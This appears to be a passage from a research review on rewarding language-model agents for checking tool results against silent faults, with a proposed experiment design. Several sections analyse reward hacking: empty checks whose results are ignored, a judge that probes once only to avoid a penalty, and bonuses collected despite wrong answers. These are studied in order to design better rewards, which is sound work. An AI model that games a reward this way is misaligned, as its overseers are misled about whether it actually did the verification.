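The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose would work poorly for silent faults. A language model judges whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call deducts 0.5 from the agent's reward, half the reward for a correct answer. This penalty almost eliminated the needless searches. But the judge's instructions count double-checking as unnecessary, and its input includes the question and the call but not the earlier tool results. A second lookup of the exchange rate would therefore usually incur the 0.5 penalty for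 the invoice agent, although with the figures used earlier, the lookup is worth only 0.071 when the tool is wrong 10% of the time.

### Rewards for checking, and how to earn them without checking

In *LocalAgent*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reward a model directly for checking. The model decides whether two pictures show the same physical object, such as a pair of earphones. It can answer at once, or mark a suspicious region in each picture and use specialised image-matching software to compare the two regions.

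To decide where a check is worthwhile, the researchers first run the untrained model on each training example with and without the tool's results. If the model is right only with the results, they label the example "use the tool". If it is right without them, they label it "no tool". They then relabel some examples in each group as uncertain. During GRPO training, a valid call earns a bonus on "use the tool" examples and a small penalty on "no tool" examples, while skipping the call has the opposite effect. Repeated or malformed calls receive the lowest tool reward.

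If the trainer adds this bonus to the reward for the answer, the model can earn the bonus even when its answer is wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore limit how much the extra terms can add or subtract when the answer is wrong. The table uses made-up values for an example labelled "use the tool": 1 for a right answer, plus 0.3 for making the call or minus 0.3 for omitting it, 0.1 for correct formatting, and a limit of 0.05 in either direction on the extra terms when the answer is wrong.

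| What the model does | Simple sum | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool, uses the result, answers correctly | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Calls the tool, ignores the result, answers correctly | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Makes no call, answers correctly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calls the tool, ignores the result, answers wrongly | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Makes no call, answers wrongly | −0.20 | −0.05 |

With the limit, an empty check adds only 0.10 to the reward for a wrong answer instead of 0.60, which stops the model from neglecting the answer to collect bonuses. But an empty check still adds 0.60 to the reward for a right answer, as much as a check that the model uses.

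The model called the tool on only 12.1% of test examples and reached an average accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 75.8% for a model trained without tools. When Guo and colleagues trained without the labels, the model called the tool on 30.7% of examples and was slightly less accurate, at 79.4%. The trained model was also more likely to check examples that the untrained model had got wrong. When comparing two pictures, it checked 11.3% of these examples and 6.8% of those that the untrained model had got right.

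Even so, most of the improvement on these pairs must have come from better judgement without a check. The untrained model was wrong on about 23% of pairs, and the trained model checked 11.3% of those pairs, so checks could have corrected at most about 2.6% of all pairs. Accuracy rose by nearly 11 percentage points, so checks directly account for at most a quarter of the gain. As in the zoom experiment, reinforcement learning improved the model's unaided ability more than its use of the tool.

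A trainer who plants silent faults could easily produce similar labels, since the trainer knows which results are wrong. But the agent can see when two pictures are hard to tell apart, and it can't see that 4.98 is wrong. Suppose 10% of rates are wrong and nothing distinguishes them. If a check earns 0.3 on a wrong rate and loses $x$ on a right one, and omitting the check does the reverse, then the extra reward for checking is on average

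$$0.1\times0.6-0.9\times2x.$$

This is positive only if $x$ is below about 0.033. With a larger penalty, the labels would teach the agent not to check, even though they were perfectly accurate.

Ma and colleagues tested another reward for checking, a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that followed a use of the zoom tool. Its weakness is that any zoom earns the bonus on a question the model can already answer. If every attempt in a GRPO group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the bonus, just as it can magnify a small length penalty. In the experiment, Qwen2.5-VL used the tool more, both on questions it could already answer and on those it could not, and the gain and the harm from using it also increased. Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool, changed little.

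*VeriCUA* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge can probe the computer before deciding, and it receives a larger penalty for a wrong verdict if it has not probed at all. The paper adds this penalty because a reward based only on the outcome treats a lucky guess the same as a verdict based on evidence. But a single probe is enough to avoid the larger penalty. If the penalty for a wrong verdict were 1.0 without a probe and 0.5 with one, a judge that is wrong 20% of the time would gain an average of 0.1 by probing, even if it ignored the result.

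It is harder to earn a reward for evidence without doing the work. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) describes an agent that investigates misleading combinations of text and images. It compares the evidence the agent cites, $\hat E$, with a reference list, $E^*$:

$$R_{\text{evidence}}=\frac{|\hat E\cap E^*|}{|\hat E\cup E^*|}.$$

An agent that cites four tool results when only one is relevant gets a reward of 0.25, so it gains nothing by citing everything. It gets this reward only if it has correctly identified the source of the misinformation. The drawback is that someone has to know in advance which evidence matters.

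A trainer could find empty checks by the invoice agent by changing what the second source returns. The trainer would rerun the agent from the check onwards, with the second source sometimes returning 4.70 and sometimes 4.98. If the invoice is the same either way, the check did not affect it. This requires extra runs, but it directly tests whether the agent uses the information it obtains.

### What the experiments leave untested

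| Study | What earned a reward | Faults in training | Evidence on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PALADIN* | Nothing, as the agent imitates examples | Visible errors | Better recovery from visible errors |
| Xu and colleagues | Correct calls and answers, or noticing a fault | Visible errors and wrong content | Not measured |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Correct results | None planted | Better or worse judging of its own reasoning |
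| Raoof and colleagues | Passing the task's tests | None planted | More or fewer self-corrections |
| Ma and colleagues | Correct answers | None planted | Less harm from the tool, little more correction of hard failures |
| Yang and colleagues | Correct answers | None planted | More needless searches when a cue is present |
| Guo and colleagues | Correct answers and well-placed checks | None planted | Selective checks, on 12% of examples |

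None of these experiments combines silent corruption with a reward that depends only on the finished task. Sakib's experiment comes closest, but it also includes visible errors. None of the experiments varies the delay between a fault and its effect during training, or reports whether an agent that learns to check for one kind of silent fault also checks for another.

To settle the main question, an experiment would train two groups of agents on the same tasks with the same planted faults. One group would receive only the outcome reward, and the other would also receive a reward for checking. Both groups would train with several different delays between a fault and its effect. Moving the invoice task's fourteen unrelated steps, as described earlier, would vary this delay and also change how long the agent waits for its reward.

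| Position of the unrelated steps | Lookup | Multiplication | Invoice | Lookup to first use | Lookup to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lookup | Step 17 | Step 19 | Step 30 | 2 steps | 13 steps |
| Between lookup and multiplication | Step 3 | Step 19 | Step 30 | 16 steps | 27 steps |
| After the multiplication | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 30 | 2 steps | 27 steps |

The second and third arrangements have the same wait for the reward but differ in how long the rate sits in the agent's notes before the agent first uses it. The first and third have the same time before first use but differ in the wait for the reward. Splitting the unrelated steps between two positions would give intermediate delays.

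Both groups need an independent second source, because without one, a check can't lead to a correct invoice. Whether repeating the same call counts as a check depends on the fault. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tests software that makes each query twice and rejects the result if the two answers differ too much. When 30%, 50% and 70% of results were corrupted, the software accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of all results, and none of those it accepted was corrupt. These rates are close to the chance that two independent results are both clean, which is 49%, 25% and 9%. The software discards many good results, and it wouldn't detect a fault that makes a tool return 4.98 every time. An experiment with only short-lived faults might teach agents to repeat calls when they should consult another source.

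The agents' starting behaviour matters too. The experimenter could show both groups a few examples before training so that agents with only an outcome reward can discover the benefit of checking. Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised average scores on three benchmarks from 15.1% to 21.7% for a model that had first learned from examples, but only from 2.7% to 3.6% for one that had not.

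After training, the experimenter should remove the reward for checking and measure four things:

- how often agents check the rate before they approve the total
- how often a check leads to a correct invoice
- how often agents reject a correct rate
- how often the invoice changes when the second source gives a different answer

The tests should include new tools and new kinds of fault, such as a table with missing rows, to find out whether the agents have learned a general habit of checking or a response to a particular cue. Another group, trained with working tools, would show how much training alone changes checking. It would also be useful to compare an untrained agent that has to review its answer before submitting, because Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi found that forced reflection led to perfect accuracy on corrupted problems without any training.

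About 200 test runs per group are enough to distinguish a checking rate of 10% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence. The experimenter would also have to repeat the training several times. Results varied widely between pairs of training runs in Sakib's experiment, which suggests that a single pair could easily mislead.

If both groups learn to check equally well in every arrangement, an outcome reward is enough for this task. If only the group with the extra reward learns to check, and its invoices change depending on what the second source returns, the outcome reward was too weak or too rare to teach checking. If that group's invoices don't change, its agents have learned to check without using the results.

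The arrangements would help explain any failure. With plain GRPO, a longer wait for the reward should make little difference here, because the total number of steps stays the same. It should matter more with discounting. If agents check less when the rate has been in their notes for longer, it is more likely because they trust their notes more than a fresh tool result.
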